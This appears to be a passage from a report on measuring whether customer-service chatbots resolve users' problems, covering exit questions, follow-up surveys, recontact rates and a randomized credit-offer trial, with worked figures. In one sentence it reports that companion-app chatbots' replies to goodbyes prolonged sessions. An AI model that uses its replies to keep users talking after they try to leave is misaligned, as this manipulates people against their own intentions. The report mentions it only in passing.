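The simplest way to learn the causes is to ask a random sample of users whether they got what they came for. If everyone in the sample responded, the evaluator could estimate the share of satisfied users to within 10 percentage points from about 100 answers, and to within 5 from about 400. But some people will ignore the question, and they may differ from those who answer it. The question could also prolong the session, as the chatbots' replies to goodbyes did in the companion-app experiments, so the evaluator should not count answering it as a turn.

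Following up later can catch people who thought their problem was solved and later found it wasn't. Intercom cancels the charge for a resolution if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help. But a post on its forum, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), points out that this check misses people who email or phone instead. *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), a feature request that Intercom has marked as released, proposes tracking how many customers get in touch again. Contacting a random sample of users would also reach those who gave up without trying another route.

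Exit questions and follow-up surveys can identify the users who left with their problem unsolved, but q depends on what a second turn would have achieved. The company could invite these users back to continue with the same system. If 20 of B's 30 returned and 14 of them succeeded, q for B would be between 14/30 and 24/30, or 0.47 and 0.80, depending on how many of the other 10 would have succeeded. This range includes 0.6, so it would not settle the ranking even if q were the same for both systems. If 27 returned and 20 succeeded, the range would be 0.67 to 0.77, and B would be ahead if q were the same for both. The user must still have the problem on returning, and a long delay could change the result.

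The company could instead run a randomized trial that encourages people to stay in the original session, by offering a random half of B's users a small credit for writing back if their problem remains unsolved. Suppose that 30% of users leave unsolved after turn 1 without the offer and 15% do with it, while the share of problems solved rises from 58% to 67%. If the credit affects success only by persuading people to stay, the extra 15% who stayed account for the extra 9% solved, so their success rate is 9/15 = 0.6. The trial provides no estimate for those who leave despite the offer.

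Such a trial would need many users, because only a minority change their behavior because of the offer. With 2,000 users in each group, the margin of error on the 9-point difference would be about 3 points. The estimate of q could then be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, a range still too wide to show which system is better for users who stay.
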